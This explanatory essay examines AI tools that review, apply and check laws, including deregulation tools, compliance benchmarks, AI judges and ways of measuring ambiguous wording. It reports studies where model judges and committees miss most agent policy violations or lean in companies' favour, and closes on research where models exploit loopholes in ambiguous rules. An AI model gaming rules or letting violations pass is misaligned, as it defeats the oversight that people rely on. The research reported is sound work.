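San Francisco used STARA to find every report that local law requires from city departments. The search covered almost 16 million words and found 528 reporting requirements, but the researchers haven't published its precision or recall. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), 488 could be amended. After consulting the departments, city lawyers proposed deleting 140 and changing 34.

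Some of the choices were easy. One duty was to report every two years on stands for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Other choices depended on a person's view of what a report is for, and no search of the code could settle them. For example, Supervisor Myrna Melgar asked whether the city should go on comparing women's pay with men's, according to Mission Local (2026).

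By June 2026 the proposal ran to 362 pages and had become hard to check. The official summary omitted some changes, and the board's clerk and a member of her staff had trouble working out what some parts did. Melgar ran the text through Claude to understand it. The board postponed the vote for two weeks and restored several duties, including one to share data on domestic violence. Mission Local (2026) reported in July that the ordinance then passed 7 to 4, with one member objecting that the city's surveillance technology would be audited every five years instead of every year. The departments that had to write the reports also helped choose the deletions, which is a good reason to ask the reports' readers as well.

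### The federal deregulation tool

San Francisco's system listed duties and left people to decide which to repeal. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool that also recommended what to delete. DOGE planned to examine about 200,000 federal rules and eliminate about 100,000 by January 2026, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays a Washington Post report. The tool had already helped decide on 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks.

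One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several cases where the existing wording was correct, according to Avaz's Bosnian-language article *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*. Nobody has published an error rate, so a few reported mistakes could mean either that the tool was usually right or that few people checked it. A White House spokesman said at the time that the effort was at an early stage.

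The tool was meant to identify rules that the law no longer requires. But a statute can require a regulation, merely permit it, or not authorise it at all. If Congress says that HUD "may" set standards for emergency lighting, the standards aren't required, but they are lawful and may be a good idea. Repealing a rule because no statute requires it is a policy choice that goes beyond the legal judgement that it isn't required. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the tool also targeted rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited innovation. Neither criterion has anything to do with whether a statute requires the rule.

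HUD documents show that the tool, called SweetREX, recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each section. Lawyers would review the recommendations and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions described elimination as "the default case" and asked staff who disagreed to give their reasons, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told reviewers to work in the yellow cells of a spreadsheet because the system would ignore changes anywhere else. Under this arrangement, a tired reviewer who leaves a row blank lets a misreading through. A safer form would require a reason for each deletion and show the words of the statute beside it.

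The documents also list *Loper Bright* among the criteria for judging whether a rule complies with the law. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgements from a decision so vague about how Congress delegates authority. That may be too strong, since a current model can set out arguments for both readings of a statute. But the decision leaves the final reading to judges, so neither a model nor an agency lawyer can settle the meaning beforehand.

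It is unclear whether HUD has repealed any rule because of the tool. The department withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE used AI to choose regulations, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026) reports that the White House listed 702 rules for elimination in July 2026, on top of 752 rollbacks completed since October 2025, but it does not mention the tool. These totals are far below 100,000, but the figures may not be comparable because one rollback can remove many sections.

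### Zero points for legal provisions

An exam in Poland tested more directly whether models can apply the right law to a case. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. The models could use a database of statutes and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory. The official examiners marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o, given the correct legal analysis, marked them separately.

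| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Style and language, examiners (of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total, examiners (of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total, GPT-4o (of 100) | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The models cited articles that don't exist, applied real articles to the wrong issue, or repeated articles already named in the exam question. The two larger models wrote well enough that even the examiners at first took their judgments for sound legal work.

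This was a single case with one attempt per model, and all of the models have much stronger successors. The marking also seems strict, since every model scored zero and the scores don't separate a weak answer from a nearly useless one. I would not infer from this result that current models can't find the right provision.

The gap between the two sets of marks matters more for a reviewer, because GPT-4o, even with the right answer to compare against, missed faults that the examiners considered disqualifying. An office that uses one model to check another's legal reasoning may get a similarly generous mark.

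### Clause 5

Clause 5 of the specimen bill reads "The Secretary may amend this Act by regulation." Any decent search tool can find this wording and could also list similar powers in other Acts. Whether the clause is acceptable depends first on which country's bill it is.

British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after a king who claimed the right to legislate by proclamation. Parliament can lawfully grant one, and often does. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers would ask why the Secretary needs it, which parts of the Act it should cover, and whether both Houses must approve each use. Clause 5 doesn't address these questions, so the committee would probably recommend narrowing or removing it. Parliament could ignore the advice, and no British court could then strike the clause down.

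A court could still set aside a regulation made under it, because British judges read such powers narrowly. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled against a plan to deny legal aid to people who failed a residence test. The minister could change the list of legal services in the Act, but the Court held that this power didn't allow the exclusion of a group of people. By similar reasoning, the Secretary could probably use clause 5 to move the reporting deadline, but might lose in court for using it to give the credit to hotels.

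A US court would very probably hold clause 5 itself unconstitutional. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items and tax benefits after signing them into law. The Court reasoned that such cancellations amounted to amending a statute. Only Congress can do that, by passing a new statute and presenting it to the President. Clause 5 gives a Secretary an even broader power and uses the word "amend".

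A power worded differently might survive a court challenge. In 2007 a federal trial court upheld a power to *waive* laws that stood in the way of border fences, partly because a waiver leaves the text of those laws unchanged. A tool that searches only for "amend" would miss such a power, while one that also searches for "waive", "modify" and "adjust" would return many harmless clauses. A model could sort the results and predict how a court would treat each clause, but a lawyer would need to read the cases on which the prediction is based.

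The sponsor may not need the power. If the aim was to keep the credit in line with prices, the bill can require the Secretary to raise the $20,000 each year by a published inflation rate. Such a clause would be unremarkable in either country, because the legislature sets the formula and the Secretary only applies it.

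## Checking an automated compliance analysis

Suppose the sponsor repairs the Small Clinics Tax Credit Bill and moves the reporting deadline in clause 3 to day 90, and the bill becomes law. Elm Street Clinic, also fictional, has 35 full-time and 20 half-time workers. Its manager asks an AI tool to analyze whether the clinic complies with the law.

### How mistakes reach the report

The tool has to extract the duties from the law, decide which ones apply to the clinic, gather the facts, compare them with the duties, and report the result. People who write such analyses by hand go through the same stages.

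| Stage | Possible mistake | What the manager reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the duties | The tool misses a regulation that requires clinics to keep referral letters | Nothing about referral letters |
| Decide which apply | It counts 55 people on the payroll, although the law counts a half-time worker as half an employee | "Not applicable: 50 or more employees" |
| Gather the facts | It takes the date on a draft for the date of submission | "Submitted on day 84", with a link to the draft |
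| Compare | It accepts a certificate from day 40, although auditors may not issue one before day 45 | "Certificate issued on day 40: compliant" |
| Report | It leaves a problem out of the summary | "Compliant" on page 1, "certificate not found" on page 30 |

A manager who reads the whole report and knows the Act can catch the last two mistakes. Someone has to check the clinic's records to see that the submission date is wrong. Nothing in the report shows that a regulation is missing, so the manager could verify every line and still throw away the referral letters.

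In *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that check whether companies comply with Chinese financial rules. One program needed to detect when a company had issued bonus shares, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it to look for any change in the company's capital, which can have other causes. Qwen3-235B built its checks around data fields that might not exist and ignored the column that held the answer. Both models have stronger successors.

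Missing facts are a particular problem because a tool has to detect that they are missing. *ContextLens* (2026) had models list the unknown facts in cases under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its AI Act. Two graduate students with legal backgrounds found nearly all the listed facts plausible, but on the GDPR cases, agreement among the three models was only slightly better than chance. A plausible list of unknown facts can therefore still omit an important one.

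### Hand-written rules and language models

Software was checking designs against building codes long before language models existed. Architects often work with a building information model, a digital design that stores each door and staircase as an object with measurements. If the building code requires doors to be at least 850 mm wide, a programmer writes that rule once and the software checks every door. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) cites such work on accessibility and zoning.

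This approach gives the same answer every time and can show which door failed, but someone has to write each rule and rewrite it when the building code changes. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off in finance, where early rule-based systems were precise and explainable but couldn't easily keep up with new regulations. Language models could potentially read the rules directly, and *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) cites work on both methods.

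Hand-written rules work poorly on privacy policies because a policy has no field for "sells data". *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) gives the example of a company that might describe face scans as "information derived from facial appearance". A search for "biometric" would miss that phrase, but a language model would probably understand it. Earlier research that Brackin cites found that privacy experts disagree about what some policies mean, so it can be hard to judge whether the model's reading is right.

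A tool may read a policy correctly but answer too narrow a question. Brackin examined the policies of 123 large companies and found that 77 seemed to state some practices clearly only in a section for residents of one place, such as California. A tool asked whether such a policy discloses data sales would answer yes, but a reader in Ohio might well skip that section. A tool that reads only the policy also cannot determine what the company does. To check this, researchers have compared the policies of about a million apps with the apps' actual behaviour.

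Rules about numbers are easier, and they allow both methods to be combined. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small language models to translate loan agreement conditions into formulas, which a solver then applied to the borrowers' figures. On 2,527 questions about 143 agreements, accuracy was between 92.6% and 96.8%, depending on the model family, which is equivalent to 32 to 74 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

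### How close models come to experts

To score a model, researchers need reference answers, and in compliance work the experts who supply them often disagree. Studies usually report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

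*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applicants, to document how they manage risks, data and human oversight. Companies rarely publish these files, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about invented systems, and told it to make about two-thirds of them break the law in some way. Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, supplied the reference answers. For each excerpt, three of them rated the probability of compliance with one article of the Act on a scale of 1 to 5.

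The annotators' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for several judges. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually harsh annotator and one unusually lenient one. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Some excerpts were also hard to agree on because the AI Act was new and no court had interpreted it. One excerpt about credit scoring received the ratings 1, 5 and 5.

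Of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 (the weighting penalises large gaps more than small ones). Its rating was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. This doesn't show that the model judges better than a lawyer, because the 0.863 and the 0.651 measure different things. The 0.863 measures agreement with the median of three experts, which evens out harsh and lenient ratings, while the 0.651 measures agreement between individual experts. A fairer comparison would measure how close a fourth expert comes to the same median.

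The weaker models tended to err in the companies' favour. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less lenient but matched the experts' less closely overall. Stronger models have since replaced all ten models tested.

AIReg-Bench covers only the comparison stage, because each model received the right article and a finished description of the system. *Compliance-to-Code* also covers extraction. Li and colleagues took 361 regulations for companies on the Beijing Stock Exchange and divided clauses from them into 1,159 units, each containing one rule that a company can keep or break. DeepSeek-R1 generated suggested answers, and legal and compliance experts reviewed them all. The annotators' agreement on a sample of 180 units was high (kappa = 0.866), probably in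 part because the researchers had left out the most ambiguous regulations.

Models often failed to identify where one rule ends and the next begins. DeepSeek-V3 did best, identifying the boundaries of 49.1% of them. GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on their data, was better at picking out who must do what and under which conditions, but still missed 29% of these details.

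The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B increasing amounts of help with writing programs to check the rules. It had to write the whole program in the hardest tasks, but only fill in a few missing lines in the easier ones.

| What the model received | Correct programs, all tasks | Correct programs, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation's text | 52.3% | 0.6% |
| The experts' breakdown of the rules | 61.0% | 34.1% |
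| The breakdown and the reasoning steps | 78.1% | 62.1% |

Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, so current models would score much higher. The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores because they show how much of the work is understanding the rule before writing code. Li and colleagues traced 45% of their system's failures to the stage that breaks the regulation into rules.

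Some disagreement disappears once the judges know exactly when a duty applies. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three co-authors judged 75 items under the AI Act, the GDPR and a US rule for stockbrokers. On 38 items, they disagreed with each other or with the model that had labelled the benchmark. They judged 35 of these again with the conditions for each duty written out, leaving out the three on which they had all disagreed with the model. Agreement (kappa) was then 0.73 to 0.91 between the co-authors, but only 0.57 to 0.61 between the co-authors and the model. Because of the omitted items, the second range probably overstates agreement with the model.

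The manager of Elm Street should therefore ask for a report that lists each duty with the conditions under which it applies. If the line about the clinic's size included the text of the rule for counting half-time workers, she could correct the count herself.

### What a proof of compliance proves

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a model's answers follow a customer's rules.

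The customer uploads a document that contains the rules, and a language model translates it into logic. The customer reviews the translation and tests it on sample questions. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates that answer too, and the system uses formal logic to work out whether the answer follows from the rules. If $R$ stands for the translated rules, $F$ for the facts as stated and $C$ for the conclusion, a result of "valid" means that the system has proved

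$$R \wedge F \Rightarrow C$$

In words, if the rules and facts are as given, the conclusion must be true. For Elm Street, $R$ might be "the report is due by day 90", $F$ "the clinic submitted it on day 84" and $C$ "the report was on time". The proof would be valid even if the clinic had submitted nothing, because it assumes $F$ is true.

AWS explains this limit more clearly in the product's documentation than in its advertising. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its example is a pupil who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the system may accept the claim.

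Translation is the other gap, for the same reasons as with any solver. AWS warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements may not translate cleanly, and a tax statute usually has many nested conditions. Each document is also limited to 50,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words, so a customer would have to split a law as long as the AI Act and merge the results.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy". A valid proof has no error rate, so the missing 1% most plausibly comes from the translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by Amazon researchers, similarly reports soundness above 99% on their own benchmarks. Soundness here means, roughly, that answers the system marks as valid follow from the rules. This is a good result for comparing repeated translations,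 but a bank can't assume it would get the same figure on its own rules.

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes a system that would approve a trade only after proving that it obeys a firm's rules. Rashie promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and says the system directly satisfies a US rule for brokers, but concedes that a proof is correct only relative to the translated statement. The US rule requires risk controls that are "reasonably designed". The system could prove that an order is below the firm's $10 million limit, but not that the limit is reasonable.

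### Drawing the sample from the law

An auditor checking a compliance report should pick provisions at random from the law, including the regulations, write down the duties in each, and look for them in the report. Checking only a sample of the report's own lines would never reveal that it omits the regulation on referral letters.

Elm Street has so few duties that its manager could check them all, but a hospital group might have 1,000. Suppose its tool lists 900 of them and handles every one correctly. An auditor who works from the tool's list could check all 900 without finding a mistake. An auditor who draws just 30 duties at random from the law would find at least one omission with a probability of

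$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

Showing that a report has few errors takes a much larger sample. If the report were wrong about 1% of the duties, a random sample of 300 would contain no error only 4.9% of the time:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If a sample of 300 duties contains no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Among 1,000 duties, that still allows up to about 10 errors. The exact limit is 8, because the auditor has already cleared 300 of the duties. One error in the sample raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%, and two errors raise it to about 2.1%.

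These figures assume that the auditor makes no mistakes and draws each duty independently. Drawing whole sections is easier, but the analysis's errors tend to cluster in the same sections, so the auditor learns less from 300 duties in 20 sections than from 300 drawn from all over the law. Auditors may also count duties differently. Clause 3 contains one duty to submit a report and another to attach a certificate, which some people would count as a single duty.

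For each sampled duty, the auditor should read the provision, decide whether it applies, open the original record and reach a verdict before looking at the tool's. An auditor who reads the tool's verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it.

Verdicts of "compliant" and "not applicable" need the most attention, because a company has less reason to question them than a finding that it broke the rules. *CXBench* (2026) tested AI agents that handle customer service in regulated industries. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since surpassed, judged whether the agents had followed the rules, and an expert checked 120 of the cases.

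| | Expert: failed | Expert: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model: failed | 83 | 4 |
| Model: passed | 10 | 23 |

The judge model found 83 of the 93 failures (89% recall), and 95% of the cases it flagged were failures. But 10 of the 33 cases it passed (30%) were also failures. That percentage would be much lower among agents that rarely broke the rules. It could also be higher on new cases, because the researchers used these 120 to refine the judge.

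*CXBench* links each rule it applies to its source regulation, which helps an auditor find the right provision. The paper rightly warns that these links don't show that the interpretation is legally correct or that the list of rules is complete.

A low error rate can also hide one very serious error. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) scored nearly 9,000 contract clauses written by four small models. It rated each clause by its worst defect instead of its average quality, because a clear and well-organised clause may still be void. A hospital group might survive ten late forms but not the loss of its licence, so its auditor should check every duty that carries a severe penalty and sample the rest.

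Narayanan and Singh had people review about 10% of the clauses, chosen partly because they looked severe or unusual. This is a sensible way to find bad clauses, but the error rate in that selection isn't a valid estimate for the whole set. An auditor who needs an overall error rate also has to draw a random sample.

### A second model as the checker

Paying lawyers to check 300 duties is expensive, and asking another model costs almost nothing, but the second model may make many of the same mistakes as the first. For example, the first model might be wrong on 50 of 1,000 duties and the second on 10% of duties overall. If the second model is as accurate on those 50 as on the rest, 5 errors will get past both. If it gets 60% of the 50 wrong, 30 errors will remain.

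Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using the two best models may not solve the problem.

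Those questions covered general knowledge, and the models are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The models couldn't search for sources, and a few questions referred to documents they hadn't seen, so some of these shared errors might disappear if the models could look up the law.

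The 15 models averaged 75% accuracy. If each had been right 75% of the time and they had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which model to believe without already knowing the answer.

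A committee can also look reliable while missing most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 check 30 runs of AI agents for breaches of the agents' policies. The committee agreed with the human reviewers on 24 runs, or 80%. But the people had found five violations, of which the committee found one, and it flagged two runs that the people had cleared. A program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with the people on 25 runs. Kappa corrects for this. Chance alone would produce agreement on 76.7% of the runs, so

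$$\kappa = \frac{0.800 - 0.767}{1 - 0.767} \approx 0.14$$

The sample is tiny, the two human annotators agreed only moderately (0.52), and the policies weren't laws. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors now. But they were among the strongest models of 2026, and a company that reported only the 80% figure would have given its regulator a false impression.

A second model is useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong and a person can find out which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both models may miss the same error. To measure how often this happens, an office can plant errors in a report, as researchers do with citations, and count how many of the errors missed by the first model are also missed by the second. Giving the second model a different task helps, such as listing the duties in the law without seeing the first model's list.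 Both models may still overlook the same duty, but the second won't copy the omission from the first.

### Who is liable for a wrong analysis

An organisation usually remains responsible for its compliance duties, whatever tools it uses. Rashie writes that FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers in the United States, applies the same rules whether or not a firm uses AI, and expects firms to supervise AI tools as rigorously as human communications. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

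Careful use of a tool may reduce a penalty even if it doesn't remove the duty to comply. US tax law waives some penalties for people who had reasonable cause for a mistake and acted in good faith. The Tax Court has repeatedly refused to excuse taxpayers who blamed their software, though in 2011 it did excuse a man who had made a single data-entry error. A clinic with records of a proper audit would have a better case for a waiver than one that had accepted the tool's conclusion unchecked, though both would still owe the tax.

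Giving a wrong analysis to a regulator can be an offence in itself. Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies incorrect or incomplete information in reply to an authority's request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the regulator's own tool makes the mistake, the company can usually appeal the decision, but getting compensation is much harder.

A company may be able to recover some of its loss from whoever supplied the analysis. A lawyer or accountant who signs an analysis owes the client reasonable care and can't pass that duty on to a model. It is harder to recover money from software vendors, because their contracts often exclude liability for legal conclusions or limit it to the fees paid. If a wrong report led Elm Street to claim a credit it wasn't entitled to, the clinic would have to repay the $20,000 and might recover only a year's subscription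 fee from the vendor.

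## Testing for ambiguous wording

Clause 4 of the specimen bill reads, "The credit covers care for patients or children referred by a public agency." An auditor checking Elm Street Clinic could not tell from this wording whether the credit covers care for an adult who walks in without a referral, because "referred by a public agency" could describe only the children or both the patients and the children.

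Wording can be unclear in different ways, and clause 4 has examples of each.

| Kind of problem | Example in clause 4 | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous grammar: the words fit together in more than one way | "Referred by a public agency" may limit "children" or "patients or children" | Reorder the sentence |
| Vague term: some cases are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside it | A school nurse tells a parent to try the clinic, which may or may not be a referral | Define the term |
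| Gap: the text has no words that answer the question | Clause 2 gives the clinic $20,000, but only one in ten of its patients qualifies | Add a rule |

### Two readings of clause 4

Courts have rules of thumb for such sentences, called canons, but two of them conflict here. *Reading Law*, by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, lists a last-antecedent canon, under which a pronoun generally refers to the "nearest reasonable antecedent". Courts often treat limiting phrases the same way, so "referred by a public agency" would limit only "children". But under the book's series-qualifier canon, a phrase after a simple list normally applies to the whole list, so "referred by a public agency" would limit "patients" too.

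The US Supreme Court has used both approaches. In 2016 it interpreted a law that lengthens sentences for people with an earlier conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". By six votes to two, it held that the last five words limited only the last offence, so a man whose earlier victim was an adult got the longer sentence. In 2021 it took the other approach to a law about automatic dialling, partly because a comma came before the limiting phrase.

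The readings of clause 4 have these results:

| Person receiving care | The phrase limits only "children" | The phrase limits both |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with an agency referral | Covered | Covered |
| Adult without one | Covered | Not covered |
| Child with an agency referral | Covered | Covered |
| Child without one | Not covered, if "patients" means adults | Not covered |

The "if" matters because a child who receives care is normally a patient. If "patients" includes children, the first reading covers everyone, and the words about referred children are redundant. Courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant, but the second reading has a milder form of the same problem because it doesn't need "or children".

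A drafter can express either meaning clearly:

> The credit covers care for adults. It also covers care for a child if a public agency referred the child.

> The credit covers care for a patient of any age if a public agency referred the patient.

If a clinic treats 3,000 adults, 150 of them referred by public agencies, the first version covers all 3,000 and the second covers 150. Neither version defines a referral or specifies what a clinic gets if only some of its patients qualify.

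### Giving one clause to many readers

At the hearing in the dialling case, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, *Prompting from the bench*, 2025). A drafting office can run a smaller poll before a bill passes. It gives several people the clause and a set of invented cases, asks them separately whether the clause covers each case, and looks for cases on which they disagree.

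Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn the answers into a score. If $\bar{x}$ is the average answer for a case, counting "covered" as 1 and "not covered" as 0, the score is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. Ten invented readers might judge clause 4 like this:

| Case | Readers who answer "covered" | Score |
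|---|---|---|
| Adult with an agency referral | 10 | 0 |
| Child with an agency referral | 10 | 0 |
| Adult without one | 6 | 0.96 |
| Child without one | 2 | 0.64 |

The clause's score is the average, 0.40. Without the two easy cases, the same clause would score 0.80. An office can therefore use the score to compare two drafts on the same cases with the same readers, but not to set a general limit for acceptable ambiguity.

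Dong and colleagues also ask each question in reverse, because some readers think that a rule doesn't address a case at all. Their example is a school rule that students cannot use AI for homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A reader who says that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this counts as one half. With $n$ readers, where $x_k$ is reader $k$'s answer and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers, the score splits into two parts:

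$$d = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

The score is 1 if ten readers are all undecided, and also if five firmly give one answer and five the other. The whole score comes from the first part when readers are undecided and from the second when they firmly disagree. A large first part suggests a gap or a vague term. A large second part suggests two competing readings, although readers may also split because they want different outcomes.

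Human readers are affordable for a few important clauses. Dong and colleagues paid Americans $6 each to judge 20 cases under two university speech policies, a task that typically took 18 minutes. At that price, 30 people could judge clause 4 and one redraft for $180, plus the recruitment website's fee.

Using language models as test readers is cheaper than using people. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 invent cases and people with different interests, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as each of those people. In a test on 20 speech policies, the simulated readers' ranking from least to most ambiguous had a correlation of 0.48 with a human panel's ranking (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). This is a moderate result on a single subject, and both models now have successors.

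Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse. In another test, Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded decisive but would lead readers to disagree, and others that sounded vague but wouldn't. The direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed this test to expose that weakness, so it doesn't show how often direct ratings fail on ordinary text.

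Asking a model directly about ambiguity may work better when the model is told what kinds of fault to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a set of business tasks and gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a list of ambiguity types. All four were very good at finding imprecise definitions and inconsistent information, but they differed considerably on other types. They were also told that each task contained exactly three types, so the test can't show how many false alarms they would raise on a clearly worded bill.

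Some evidence suggests that ambiguity scores predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a model score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When they compared a contract that later led to a dispute with one that didn't, the disputed contract had the lower clarity score about 75% of the time. Nobody seems to have run the same test on statutes.

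### Rewriting a rule until the readers agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to revise rules automatically using disagreement among models. The rules were 56 principles for chatbots, adapted from Anthropic's published list for guiding Claude, so the results don't transfer directly to statutes. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

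For the rewriting, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation 12 times. Each time it followed a different instruction about how to interpret rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of the 12 judgements that reach the answer $y$. The entropy is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept versions that reduced the entropy. They tested the results on 5,000 other conversations.

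| A response originally had to | The revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Must not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, religion and so on | Must not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
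| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Must prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Must prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first rule seems to have changed substantially, from a duty to oppose torture to a duty not to promote it. A chatbot that answers a question about pasta without mentioning torture arguably breaks the original rule but clearly obeys the new one. This change may also explain much of the fall in disagreement, since most conversations have nothing to do with torture.

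He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Either redraft of clause 4 would probably nearly eliminate disagreement about unreferred adults. A program that selected wording only for agreement could therefore pick either one, and that choice would determine whether the credit covers 2,850 of a clinic's adult patients.

He and colleagues also reduced disagreement without changing the rules, by telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation. Drafters should be careful with this approach. If every reader of clause 4 is told to attach the last phrase to the nearest noun, they will all agree, but a court that prefers the other canon can still read the clause differently.

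### Readers with a reason to look

People often settle on one meaning without noticing another, so a neutral panel can agree on what a clause means when a motivated lawyer would dispute it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models find the second meaning when it helps them.

In one task, a model acted as a tax agent under a law with the same kind of defect as clause 4. For example, a client pays 30% if she lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and otherwise pays 10%. If she is single, lives outside Texas and has donated, her rate depends on how the condition is grouped. Under "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", she pays 30% because her donation is enough. She pays 10% under "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)", which requires her to live in Texas.

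The researchers then swapped the two rates. A model that always grouped the words the same way would pay the lower rate in only one version, while a model that chose whichever reading was cheaper would pay it in both. A second task used an ambiguous rule in a card game. The researchers also tested whether the models followed clear rules and could identify what the other side wanted.

| Model | Obeyed clear tax rules | Said the government wanted the higher tax | Obeyed clear game rules | Knew what the opponent wanted |
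|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.9% | 37.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.6% | 37.5% | 94.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 39.1% | 99.7% | 100% |

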